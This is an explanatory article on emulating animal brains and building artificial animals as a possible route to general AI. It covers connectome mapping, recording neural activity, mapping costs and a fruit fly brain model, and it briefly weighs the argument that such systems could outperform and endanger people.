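# Artificial Animals: Emulating Animal Brains and Behaviour as a Route to Artificial General Intelligence, and the Risks

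## What an artificial animal is, and the argument that it could lead to general intelligence

An artificial animal is a computer model or machine built to reproduce an animal's brain, its behaviour, or both. Examples include a program that simulates the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, a robot fish that holds its place in a current by sight, and a simulated creature that learns to find food in a virtual landscape. Many people build artificial animals to understand nervous systems. Some researchers also think artificial animals could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Some argue further that an AGI would outperform people, because computers can run faster and exchange information faster than brains.

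Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on trying to copy brains. The motives they list include basic science and testing psychiatric and neurological treatments. Some people also hope the work will lead to AI systems with an architecture like our own, whose behaviour might be easier to align with human values.

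### Neurons, spikes, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, combines them and passes a signal on. A typical neuron has branches called dendrites that collect input and a long fibre called the axon that carries output. It keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down, and if it rises past a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the axon. A stronger input makes spikes come sooner or more often, but doesn't make them bigger. Zanichelli and colleagues give rates of one or two spikes a second for some fly sensory neurons at rest and more than 200 for others under stimulation, while human cortical neurons often average between 0.5 and 4. Some neurons don't spike, and most of those in the roundworm *C. elegans* probably pass on smoothly varying voltages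 instead.

Neurons meet at synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a gap about 20 to 30 nanometres wide (Schons, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*). The chemical moves the receiving neuron's voltage towards its threshold at an excitatory synapse, or away from it at an inhibitory one, and some synapses have a stronger effect than others. A fruit fly's brain has about 50 million synapses, and estimates for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

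Synapses also strengthen, weaken, form and disappear with use, and learning depends heavily on this plasticity. Zebrafish larvae five days old already learn to ignore a repeated harmless stimulus, and roundworms come to prefer odours that have accompanied food. A connectome records the synapses at one moment, so a model that holds them fixed cannot learn in this way. Brains also rely on neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. The roundworm has only about 300 neurons, yet its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules whose effects last from seconds to hours.

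A modeller has to decide how much of a real neuron's detail to keep. The simplest spiking model is the point neuron, which has no internal shape and fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track the channels through which charged particles cross the membrane. Schons estimates that this extra detail easily multiplies the number of parameters by 100, and that a single neuron can have 50,000 parameters.

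### Copying a brain, training an animat, borrowing a principle

People often run together three projects that take quite different things from animals.

To emulate a brain, researchers record the activity of an animal's nervous system, map its wiring and build a model whose parts correspond to the animal's neurons and synapses. They then test the model by its behaviour, because a correct model should behave like the animal without being programmed to.

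An animat is an artificial animal built to survive in an environment. It does not copy a particular brain, and its parts need not correspond to any real animal's neurons. Its designer gives it senses, possible actions and a few signals with special status, such as those that accompany food or pain, then uses learning or evolution to find a controller that works. S. W. Wilson defined the animat in the 1980s and later proposed it as a path to AI.

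Brain-inspired AI uses principles learned from brains without copying any individual brain. The artificial neural networks behind today's language models borrow the idea of simple units joined by weighted connections, although Schons says they have very little in common with brain tissue. Another example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues call it AI's version of the associative learning that psychologists study in animals. Similarly, aeroplanes fly with jet engines and a metal frame, without copying a bird's feathers and muscles, a comparison used in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

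The projects can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because a lifelike animal on a screen is weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain. One fly model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has an anatomically detailed body of 67 segments, and it walks and flies along paths recorded from real flies. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network that was trained to imitate those flies and uses no fly's wiring, though a viewer could easily take the model for an emulated fly. In a mixed case, a model of the fly's visual system takes its connections from a connectome and gets many of its remaining parameters by training on a motion-detection task.

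### Simulation and emulation

The usual distinction between simulation and emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They define a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator runs an old machine's software on a new one by reproducing what the old processor and memory did at each step, usually without modelling the electronics underneath.

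They also give a formal version. Let the original system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and produce outputs through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X(t), rule F and output function G, simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as the original's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes models whose outputs match only because someone chose a convenient G.

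The strict definition is hard to apply to brains because as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that two almost identical starting states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then diverge from the original, as long as it does something the original might have done.

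Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. Such a model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, and may do very well on material like the diary. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Likewise, an animat that walks like a fly will differ from an emulated fly in situations that their designers did not foresee.

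### What counts as a minimal emulation

Almost any model copies some internal causes and leaves out others, so the word "emulation" needs a floor. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapses, constrains its wiring;
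- it represents the diversity of cell types;
- its neurons are at least point neurons;
- it runs at the time scale of spikes.

Meeting the conditions makes a model a candidate but doesn't show that it is accurate. The report treats accuracy as a separate, quantitative question of how well the model's predictions match biological data.

The report's threshold for "whole brain" is at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. The website's threshold is stricter, at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. A fly model of 127,400 neurons has 91% of the report's upper count of 140,000 for the fly brain, so it meets the report's threshold but not the website's.

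The five conditions do not require plasticity, neuromodulation or a body. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation of a mouse without ever learning anything, a serious gap in a candidate for general intelligence. Schons, who led the work on the report, uses a stricter standard for what he calls biologically faithful emulation. It requires neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body, and he says no existing model should count as fully accurate. How readers judge claims such as that of a fruit fly "upload" in 2026 depends heavily on which standard they use.

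### Five animals as yardsticks

Zanichelli and colleagues organise their survey around five species, and the same five come up throughout the literature.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 0.08 mm³ |
| Adult fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 (about 166,000 with the nerve cord) | about 0.04 mm³ |
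| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1,000–1,400 cm³ |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The cost of mapping the brain rises accordingly. Even small animals such as roundworms search for food, sleep and learn. Zebrafish larvae hunt, and male flies court with songs made by vibrating their wings. Automated analysis of fly posture has identified more than 100 distinct behavioural states.

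Neuron counts indicate the size of the engineering task in emulating a brain, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. About 69 billion of a human's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume.

### The argument in steps

The case for artificial animals as a route to AGI, and for worrying about it, goes as follows.

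1. A computer can reproduce an animal.
2. Animal intelligence is most of general intelligence, so the remaining distance to AGI is comparatively short.
3. The copy runs faster than a living brain and communicates faster than people do.
4. It therefore outperforms people.
5. It is therefore dangerous to them.

Different writers supply different parts of this, and each step can fail while the others hold.

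The physical Church–Turing thesis provides a theoretical basis for the claim that a computer can reproduce an animal. It holds that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If a brain's activity is a computation of this kind, a computer can carry it out. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this does not make the job feasible. They also hypothesise that the modeller needs only a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, rather than an understanding of how the whole brain produces intelligence, which makes the job look more manageable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly divides the work into scanning a particular brain and making the scan function. A scan alone is comparable to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network.

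Experts are fairly confident that brain emulation is possible in principle. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call an emulation at the scale of the human brain plausible. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now regard it as "a matter of when, not if", probably a few decades off, with smaller animals first. However, these are the views of people who work on the problem, and nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. If it needs the states of individual molecules, emulation could stall for a very long time. That would not affect animats, because they don't require a brain scan.

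Shevlin and colleagues make the best case that animals have general intelligence, which they describe as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of different tasks. They find it in the social learning of bees, the long-range navigation of migratory birds, and the memory and tool use of crows and their relatives. In 2019 they wrote that the most ingenious AI fell dramatically short of many animals. That comparison is now out of date. By 2025 Schons was writing that language models surpass people on many cognitive tasks, and engineers built those models without copying an animal. An older reason for doubt is that some of what impresses us in animals may be specialised skill. Nick Bostrom, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, notes that bats interpret sonar better than people do, and he counts this as superhuman performance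 in a narrow domain. A perfect copy of a simple animal, such as a roundworm, would also have only that animal's abilities.

The definition of emulation does not specify a speed, and Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly allow the copy to run at a different speed from the original. The copy can be slower. Schons reports that when a team at Fudan University ran a much simplified model of all 86 billion human neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, five minutes of brain time took about ten hours, a slowdown of 120 times. Fast communication between brain models is a further assumption, because a computer can send a file of synapse strengths almost instantly, but the receiving model may be unable to use it.

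Speed alone also does not determine whether an emulated animal would outperform a human. An emulated mouse that ran a thousand times faster than a living one would make a mouse's decisions a thousand times sooner, but it still could not read a contract unless someone had changed it in ways that go beyond copying a mouse's brain.

The argument that AI would be dangerous if it outperformed people usually rests on what people have done to other species. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that humans, as the most intelligent animal, completely dominate the others whenever interests conflict. But the paper uses "intelligence" to include the effective pursuit of goals. A system could beat people at most tasks and have no goals that conflict with theirs, or no means of acting on such goals. Harm could also come sooner, if people misuse a system well short of human ability.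 The risk that the artificial animals themselves might suffer depends even less on outperforming people, since suffering would require neither general intelligence nor speed.

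## Mapping an animal's brain and recording its activity

Researchers can record a brain's activity only while the animal is alive, and mapping the wiring destroys the brain. A team that wants both a recording and a map from the same animal must therefore make the recording first.

### Slicing, imaging and tracing a brain

To map a brain, researchers first treat it after death with chemicals that preserve its structure and stain it. They then have to photograph the whole brain in enough detail to show single synapses. A neuron's finest branches can be less than 200 nanometres across, and the gap at a synapse is much narrower. Most teams use electron microscopes, which resolve far smaller details than light microscopes.

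In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) describe how they imaged the brain and nerve cord (the insect counterpart of the spinal cord) of a male fruit fly. They X-rayed 44 stained specimens for flaws, chose the best one and cut it with a hot knife into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Inside the microscope, a beam of gallium ions shaved 8 nanometres off a slab's surface, an electron beam scanned the fresh surface, and the cycle repeated until the slab was gone. The imaging took seven microscopes 13 months. It produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) for a block of 0.082 cubic millimetres, a third of which held no tissue.

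Software lines up the images and traces the neurons through them. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how Google's flood-filling network starts at one pixel and identifies all the others that belong to the same cell, which gives the cell's shape. Other networks detect synapses. In the male fly, they found 46 million sites where a neuron sends signals and 312 million where one receives them. The second number is larger because a fly synapse usually has several receivers. In samples that people had labelled by hand, about 82% of the connections the software detected were real, and it found about 81% of the real ones.

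Automated tracing sometimes fuses two neurons into one, and often breaks one neuron into pieces. Human proofreaders correct these errors, which takes more labour than any other part of the process. For the male fly, 29 proofreaders put in about 44 person-years over three years. They attached cell bodies to their main fibres, separated neurons that the software had fused, traced the large branches and then tried to attach every loose fragment that had at least 100 synaptic connections. AutoProof, a program trained on the proofreaders' decisions, attached about 200,000 smaller fragments with an estimated error rate of 3%, saving roughly four person-years. The dataset still contains 84.6 million loose fragments, most of them with very few synapses.

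A "complete" connectome has nearly all the neurons but far from all the synapses. In the male fly, Berg and colleagues identified the neurons on both sides of 40.1% of the detected connections, or about 125 million out of 312 million. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that in FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain, 94% of the sending sites could be assigned to a neuron but only 45% of the receiving sites, most of which sit on thin twigs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) reports that both neurons were identified for 18% of the connections in a female fly's brain and nerve cord.

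These gaps affect strong connections less. If dozens of synapses join two neurons, the map will still show the connection when half of them are missing. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which also removes many false detections. But a model built from the thresholded map leaves out the weak connections.

### Expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER

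In expansion microscopy, technicians infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells and pushes the tissue's contents apart. Twentyfold expansion widens a 25-nanometre gap to 500 nanometres, which is enough for a light microscope to show it. Light microscopes can also detect fluorescent labels attached to particular proteins, so the images show some of a synapse's chemistry, which is mostly missing from electron microscope images.

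Zanichelli and colleagues report that high-expansion methods have reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. Separate systems have imaged entire mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes could, but at a lower resolution. A mouse connectome would need both that speed and the finer resolution. The method also works less well in some animals, such as roundworms, whose tough outer skin often keeps the labels out.

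Protein barcodes are meant to reduce proofreading. Most neurons look alike in an ordinary electron micrograph, so when software loses a fibre at a damaged spot, it has no way to identify the same fibre on the far side. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gives neurons distinguishing proteins and stains these with coloured antibodies, so that each neuron appears in its own colour. Software can then look for the same colour beyond the gap. Researchers have shown in proof-of-concept work that this automatic matching is possible, but they have not yet barcoded all the neurons in a brain.

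PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, addresses the same bottleneck with better software. Schons writes in his Asimov Press essay that it can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour with very high accuracy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest automated methods have cut key error rates at least tenfold, and proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain should now cost about as much as imaging it. Google has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate by adding synthetic neurons to its training data. Even so, Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026 that a fruit fly map still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

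X-ray microscopes could also replace electron microscopes, because they can image much thicker pieces of tissue. They have resolved details below 40 nanometres, but only under specialised laboratory conditions.

### What researchers have mapped

John White and colleagues published the first connectome, that of the roundworm, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. The map combined pieces of several worms, including one male and one larva. Researchers have since mapped the brains of about ten individual worms. Between worms of the same age and sex, up to 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, although largely the same neurons touch each other.

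| Map | Neurons | Synapses | State of proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (1986) | 302 | about 5,000 | traced by hand |
| Female fly, brain (FlyWire, 2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | finished, about 33 person-years |
| Female fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 155,916 | – | some neurons only roughly proofread, about 39 person-years |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,691 | 125 million | finished, about 44 person-years |
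| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | about 100,000 | – | under way |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million | a small fraction of the neurons |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | – | 104 neurons |

The fly totals in the table count only synapses between identified neurons, while the mouse total counts every synapse the software detected. The male fly's total is more than twice FlyWire's, but the male map includes the nerve cord, and the two teams used different microscopes and synapse detectors, so the totals don't show that male flies have twice as many synapses.

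The journal *Cell* published the male fly map on 3 September 2026. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from one of the laboratories involved, calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date. Because the neck is intact, researchers can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs in one animal. Earlier studies had to match neurons from one fly's brain with those from another fly's nerve cord, and could do so for only a minority of the neurons that run between the two.

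No vertebrate has a finished whole-brain map yet. Several teams have imaged the larval zebrafish brain at synaptic resolution, and Januszewski and Jain describe a fully proofread version as upcoming. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds nearly as many neurons as an entire fly brain but is only about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres.

### Why fly maps give different neuron counts

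Published counts of the fruit fly's neurons range from about 118,000 to almost 167,000, mainly because researchers count different things. A map of the whole central nervous system, for example, includes the nerve cord, which adds around 20,000 neurons to those in the brain.

The number of neurons also depends on which ones are treated as part of the brain. FlyWire's count of 139,255 includes every neuron that reaches into the brain, but only 118,501 of these have all their synapses inside it. Most of the rest are sensory neurons, mainly light-sensitive cells from the compound eyes (about 11,000). Others run to or from the nerve cord, muscles and glands. Similarly, the male fly's 166,691 neurons include sensory fibres whose cell bodies lay outside the specimen, and the imaged tissue contained only 141,780 neuronal nuclei.

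Damage and missing tissue explain another part of the difference in neuron counts. The female brain-and-cord specimen lacked the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system, which would have added about 9,390 neurons to the 155,916 in the map. The total would then be about 165,300, close to the male's. Some analyses exclude more neurons by counting only connections of five or more synapses, which leaves 134,181 of FlyWire's neurons with any connection.

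A fly's sex has little effect on the total. Neurons that exist only in males, or that have a visibly different shape in males than in females, make up 4.8% of the male's central brain.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original roundworm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects have cut this to roughly $100. At that rate, a connectome of a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. The cost would have to fall to about $14 per neuron to meet the $1 billion budget they use as a threshold for a mouse project.

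In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse connectome with electron microscopes would take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging with 20 machines running continuously. In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons cites this estimate and says he found brain emulation absurd at the time. He now thinks a full mouse connectome could be mapped in about five years for $100 million.

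| Estimate | Total | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome 2023, imaging | $200–300 million | $3–4 |
| Wellcome 2023, proofreading | $7–21 billion | $100–300 |
| Recent zebrafish cost applied to a mouse | $7 billion | $100 |
| Budget of $1 billion | $1 billion | $14 |
| Schons 2026, whole map | $100 million | $1.40 |

Almost all of Wellcome's estimate is for human labour, so better software could remove most of the cost. But Schons's total is only a third to a half of what Wellcome allowed for imaging alone, so even if proofreading were free, imaging would have to get much cheaper too. Schons's figure assumes that light microscopes can replace electron microscopes for an entire brain at twentyfold expansion, that barcodes will work in nearly all of its neurons, and that PATHFINDER or something like it will leave very little for people to check.

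At PATHFINDER's reported speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, a mouse brain would take between 6 and 7 million hours. If people did all that work, $100 million would pay them about $15 an hour and leave nothing for imaging. That sum is realistic only if nearly all the hours are computer time, which can be split among many machines.

Mapping a mouse brain may also be harder than the zebrafish figure suggests. A mouse brain has about 6,000 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, compared with about 800 in a larval zebrafish, so there is roughly eight times as much tissue to image and trace for each neuron. Mammalian neurons also have more complicated shapes, which makes proofreading harder.

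Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost will approach $1 a neuron by 2030, which would fit Schons's total. Schons led that work, however, so it is hardly independent support. The projection also extends a trend whose later data points come from flies and fish. Their list of possible projects puts 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in a tier that starts at about $10 million. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost at least $420 million. The $100 million figure is best read as a target that three promising methods could reach if they all scale up. A cost between $420 million and a few billion dollars would still be far below Wellcome's estimate.

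### Recording a living brain

A map doesn't show what the neurons do. To find out, researchers mostly use calcium imaging, voltage imaging or electrodes.

Calcium imaging uses animals whose neurons make a fluorescent protein. The protein brightens when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron is active, and a microscope films the changes. Researchers have used it to record about a million neurons at once in mouse cortex, but it typically captures only 1 to 30 images a second. Even at 30 images a second, a neuron that fires 200 times a second will fire six or seven spikes between two images, so the film can't show each spike separately. In one of the larger roundworm studies, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 images a second, and recorded about 150 neurons in each worm's head.

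Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so it can show individual spikes. Its signals are weaker than those of calcium imaging, and the recordings are short. In larval zebrafish, the method is close to recording tens of thousands of neurons fast enough to detect spikes.

Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond. Researchers push thin probes into the brain, and each probe records the cells along its path. This usually captures a few hundred to a few thousand neurons, scattered among many others that the probes miss.

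According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by September 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish single spikes. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons. They generally used calcium imaging, which is too slow to separate spikes. Recordings last minutes or hours, at most a hundredth of the animal's lifespan.

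Improving a recording in one respect makes it worse in another. A microscope that scans more of the brain needs longer for each pass. If it scans faster, it collects less light from each neuron, and the signal becomes hard to distinguish from noise. Stronger illumination helps only up to a point, because it bleaches the fluorescent proteins and can harm the animal. Experimenters usually hold the animal's head still, which restricts its behaviour. When a roundworm moves freely, its whole nervous system bends, which makes individual neurons hard to follow. Zebrafish larvae are convenient because they are transparent, but ordinary zebrafish stay that way for only a week or two.

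The largest recordings in mice capture a million neurons, little more than 1% of the 70 million in the brain. Physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording every neuron at single-cell resolution.

Results from 2026 have not clearly changed this picture. In May the Allen Institute still described the state of the art in small animals as tens of thousands to millions of neurons. In September Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary dataset called Fish Fire&Wire, with activity from across a larval zebrafish's brain and the same fish's wiring. They don't claim it shows single spikes or say what share of the neurons it covers.

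### What the map of a dead brain leaves out

Preserved brain tissue lasts, so researchers can spend years imaging it and use more microscopes for a larger brain. But they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens. They will probably be able to map much larger brains than they can record, and will have to infer from the wiring what many of the neurons do.

A connectome doesn't contain the strength of each synapse, so researchers usually estimate how strongly two neurons are connected by counting the synapses between them. This estimate is reasonable but rough, because a synapse's effect also depends on its receptors and on the channels in the receiving cell, and electron microscopy shows very little of either. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* uses synapse counts to score how much each fly neuron influences every other, and warns that the scores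 are no substitute for experiments.

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron is partly a guess. A neural network predicts each fly neuron's main neurotransmitter from how its synapses look. Dorkenwald and colleagues assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. Their map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly from cell to cell, because the images are not sharp enough to identify them.

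Neuromodulation is even harder to map and record. Berg and colleagues mark serotonin and octopamine, two of the fly's important modulators, as "unclear" in their recommended labels because they had too little data to check the predictions. Many modulators drift beyond the synapse and act on cells with no direct connection to the neuron that released them, so no wiring diagram could show their full effect. Sensors that light up in response to modulators exist for only a few of the hundreds known.

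The best direct test of whether wiring predicts activity comes from the roundworm. Randi and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and filmed how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses. A crude map can't explain the mismatch, since the roundworm's connectome has been studied for longer than any other animal's. However, worms rely unusually heavily on chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, so the mismatch may be smaller in other animals.

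Because a connectome records a single moment, it may show the results of learning without the rules that produced them. In flies, the mushroom body, a structure needed for learning about smells, varies greatly between individuals, and some of its connections look almost random. A static map can still help explain learning if researchers combine it with other evidence. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led by Columbia University did this for part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain and built the most complete mechanistic model so far of learning in a vertebrate brain.

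Zanichelli and colleagues propose to close the gap by working out how wiring and molecular labels determine activity in small animals, then applying those rules to mammals. This requires recordings and a map from the same individual, because even closely matched worms differ in their connections. Very few such datasets exist, so Fish Fire&Wire could matter more than its size suggests. Researchers also want to switch neurons on and off during the recording, because several different explanations often fit passive recordings equally well. No one yet knows whether rules from a fish or a fly would hold in a mouse, where they would be hardest to check.

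## Turning a wiring diagram into a running model

A connectome can show that one neuron has 40 synapses onto another, but not what happens to the second neuron when the first fires. To simulate the circuit, a modeller has to add an equation for how each neuron's voltage changes over time. The equation includes numbers, such as how quickly a neuron responds and how strong a synapse is, and electron microscopes can't measure most of them. Some modellers take the numbers from earlier experiments and treat all neurons as alike. Others keep the wiring fixed and train the unknown numbers until the network can do a task.

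### A fly brain with one free parameter

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of a fruit fly's brain from the 127,400 FlyWire neurons that proofreaders had finished at the time. Each is a point neuron that follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equation. The researchers took nearly all the model's parameter values from earlier work.

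The model keeps track of two quantities for each neuron, its voltage v and its synaptic input g, both in millivolts (mV). Between spikes they change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 mV. Input pushes the voltage away from rest and the "leak" pulls it back, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The input itself fades faster, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes the input g of each neuron it reaches by a weight w:

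w = ± (number of synapses between the two neurons) × 0.275 mV

The sign depends on the predicted neurotransmitter. A neuron counts as inhibitory if more than half of its sending sites are predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. About 7% of the fly's neurons probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, and the model treats these as ordinary excitatory neurons.

The 0.275 mV per synapse is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a particular feeding motor neuron fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other constants come from earlier recordings and models of flies.

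These constants determine how many synapses must act together to make a resting neuron fire. The voltage has to rise by 7 mV, and dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests 26 synapses. That answer is too low, because a spike raises g rather than the voltage, and g has mostly faded before the voltage catches up. If N excitatory synapses deliver a spike to a resting neuron at the same moment, the equations give

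v(t) − V_rest = N × 0.275 mV × τ/(T − τ) × (e^(−t/T) − e^(−t/τ)).

The rise in voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 15.7% of N × 0.275 mV. One synapse raises the voltage by 0.043 mV, so it takes 162 of them to reach the threshold. Repeated spikes add up, so about 51 synapses are enough if each keeps delivering 100 spikes a second. A connection of five synapses, the smallest that Dorkenwald and colleagues count, raises the voltage by about 0.2 mV per spike, so it can make a neuron fire only in combination with many other connections.

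### Testing the model on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. This behaviour is a good test because the map includes both the taste neurons and the motor neurons, so researchers can follow the signal from one to the other. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar neurons fire and watched MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis's largest segment. MN9 fired, more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits with real flies bending the proboscis towards food. The response depends on the fly's own wiring, since MN9 fired in all 100 runs with the real connection weights but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers shuffled the weights at random.

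They then compared the model with living flies. They switched individual cell types on or off using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, and watched the proboscis.

| Prediction of the model | Cell types tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Drives MN9 when switched on (types already known to trigger feeding) | 10 | 8 |
| Drives MN9 when switched on (broad screen) | 11 | 10 |
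| Does not drive MN9 when switched on (broad screen) | 95 | 91 |
| Flies need it to respond to water | 6 | 5 |
| Responds to water, but flies don't need it | 5 | 4 |

Some of the model's predictions were about things nobody knew yet. Earlier work had linked taste neurons that have the Ir94e receptor to an attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons do. In real flies, switching on the Ir94e neurons reduced the response to weak sugar. Flies still responded to strong sugar, but not when the bitter neurons were switched on instead.

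The team also modelled a separate circuit, which makes flies groom their antennae when touch sensors there detect a disturbance. The model identified the main neurons that earlier experiments had found. It also predicted that only the first of two groups of touch sensors would strongly activate a particular grooming neuron, and recordings from flies agreed. The first group connects to that neuron with 103 synapses and the second with 78, so synapse counts alone would not have predicted this result. The second group probably has a weaker effect because it also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

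The model's mistakes also point to what it leaves out. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Real neurons often fire spontaneously, and a neuron can trigger a behaviour by silencing another neuron that was suppressing that behaviour. This probably explains why the model missed the role of a cell type called Phantom. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. The model can't reproduce this effect because it doesn't include neuropeptides.

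### What the 91% and 95% figures measure

Press reports have described the model as 91% or 95% accurate. The 91% is the share of 164 testable predictions that agreed with experiments. Many of these predictions were easy, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in the broad screen made flies lift the proboscis. Guessing "no" every time would have scored 87% on the screen. Without the screen, the model's accuracy falls to 84%.

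The 95% matches more than one number in the paper. The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types in the screen, which is 95%. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% stronger, 95% of the 164 predictions also stayed the same. This second number measures how often the original and altered models agree, and the altered model was right 88% of the time.

Neither percentage measures how faithfully the model reproduces a whole fly, because the tests involve only two circuits, with a few hundred neurons. They mostly check whether a certain neuron responds, or whether a fly needs it, and they don't cover flight, courtship, sleep or memory. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they prefer to compare broad differences between conditions. Those comparisons are still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Eon Systems,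 a company that Shiu later joined, used the model in its disputed fly "upload" of 2026.

Whether a connection excites or inhibits seems to matter more than its exact strength. Flies can use glutamate for either, and nobody can yet predict which for every connection in the brain. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1% to 16%. Better chemical labels could therefore improve such models more than counting synapses more precisely would.

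### Fixing the wiring and training the rest

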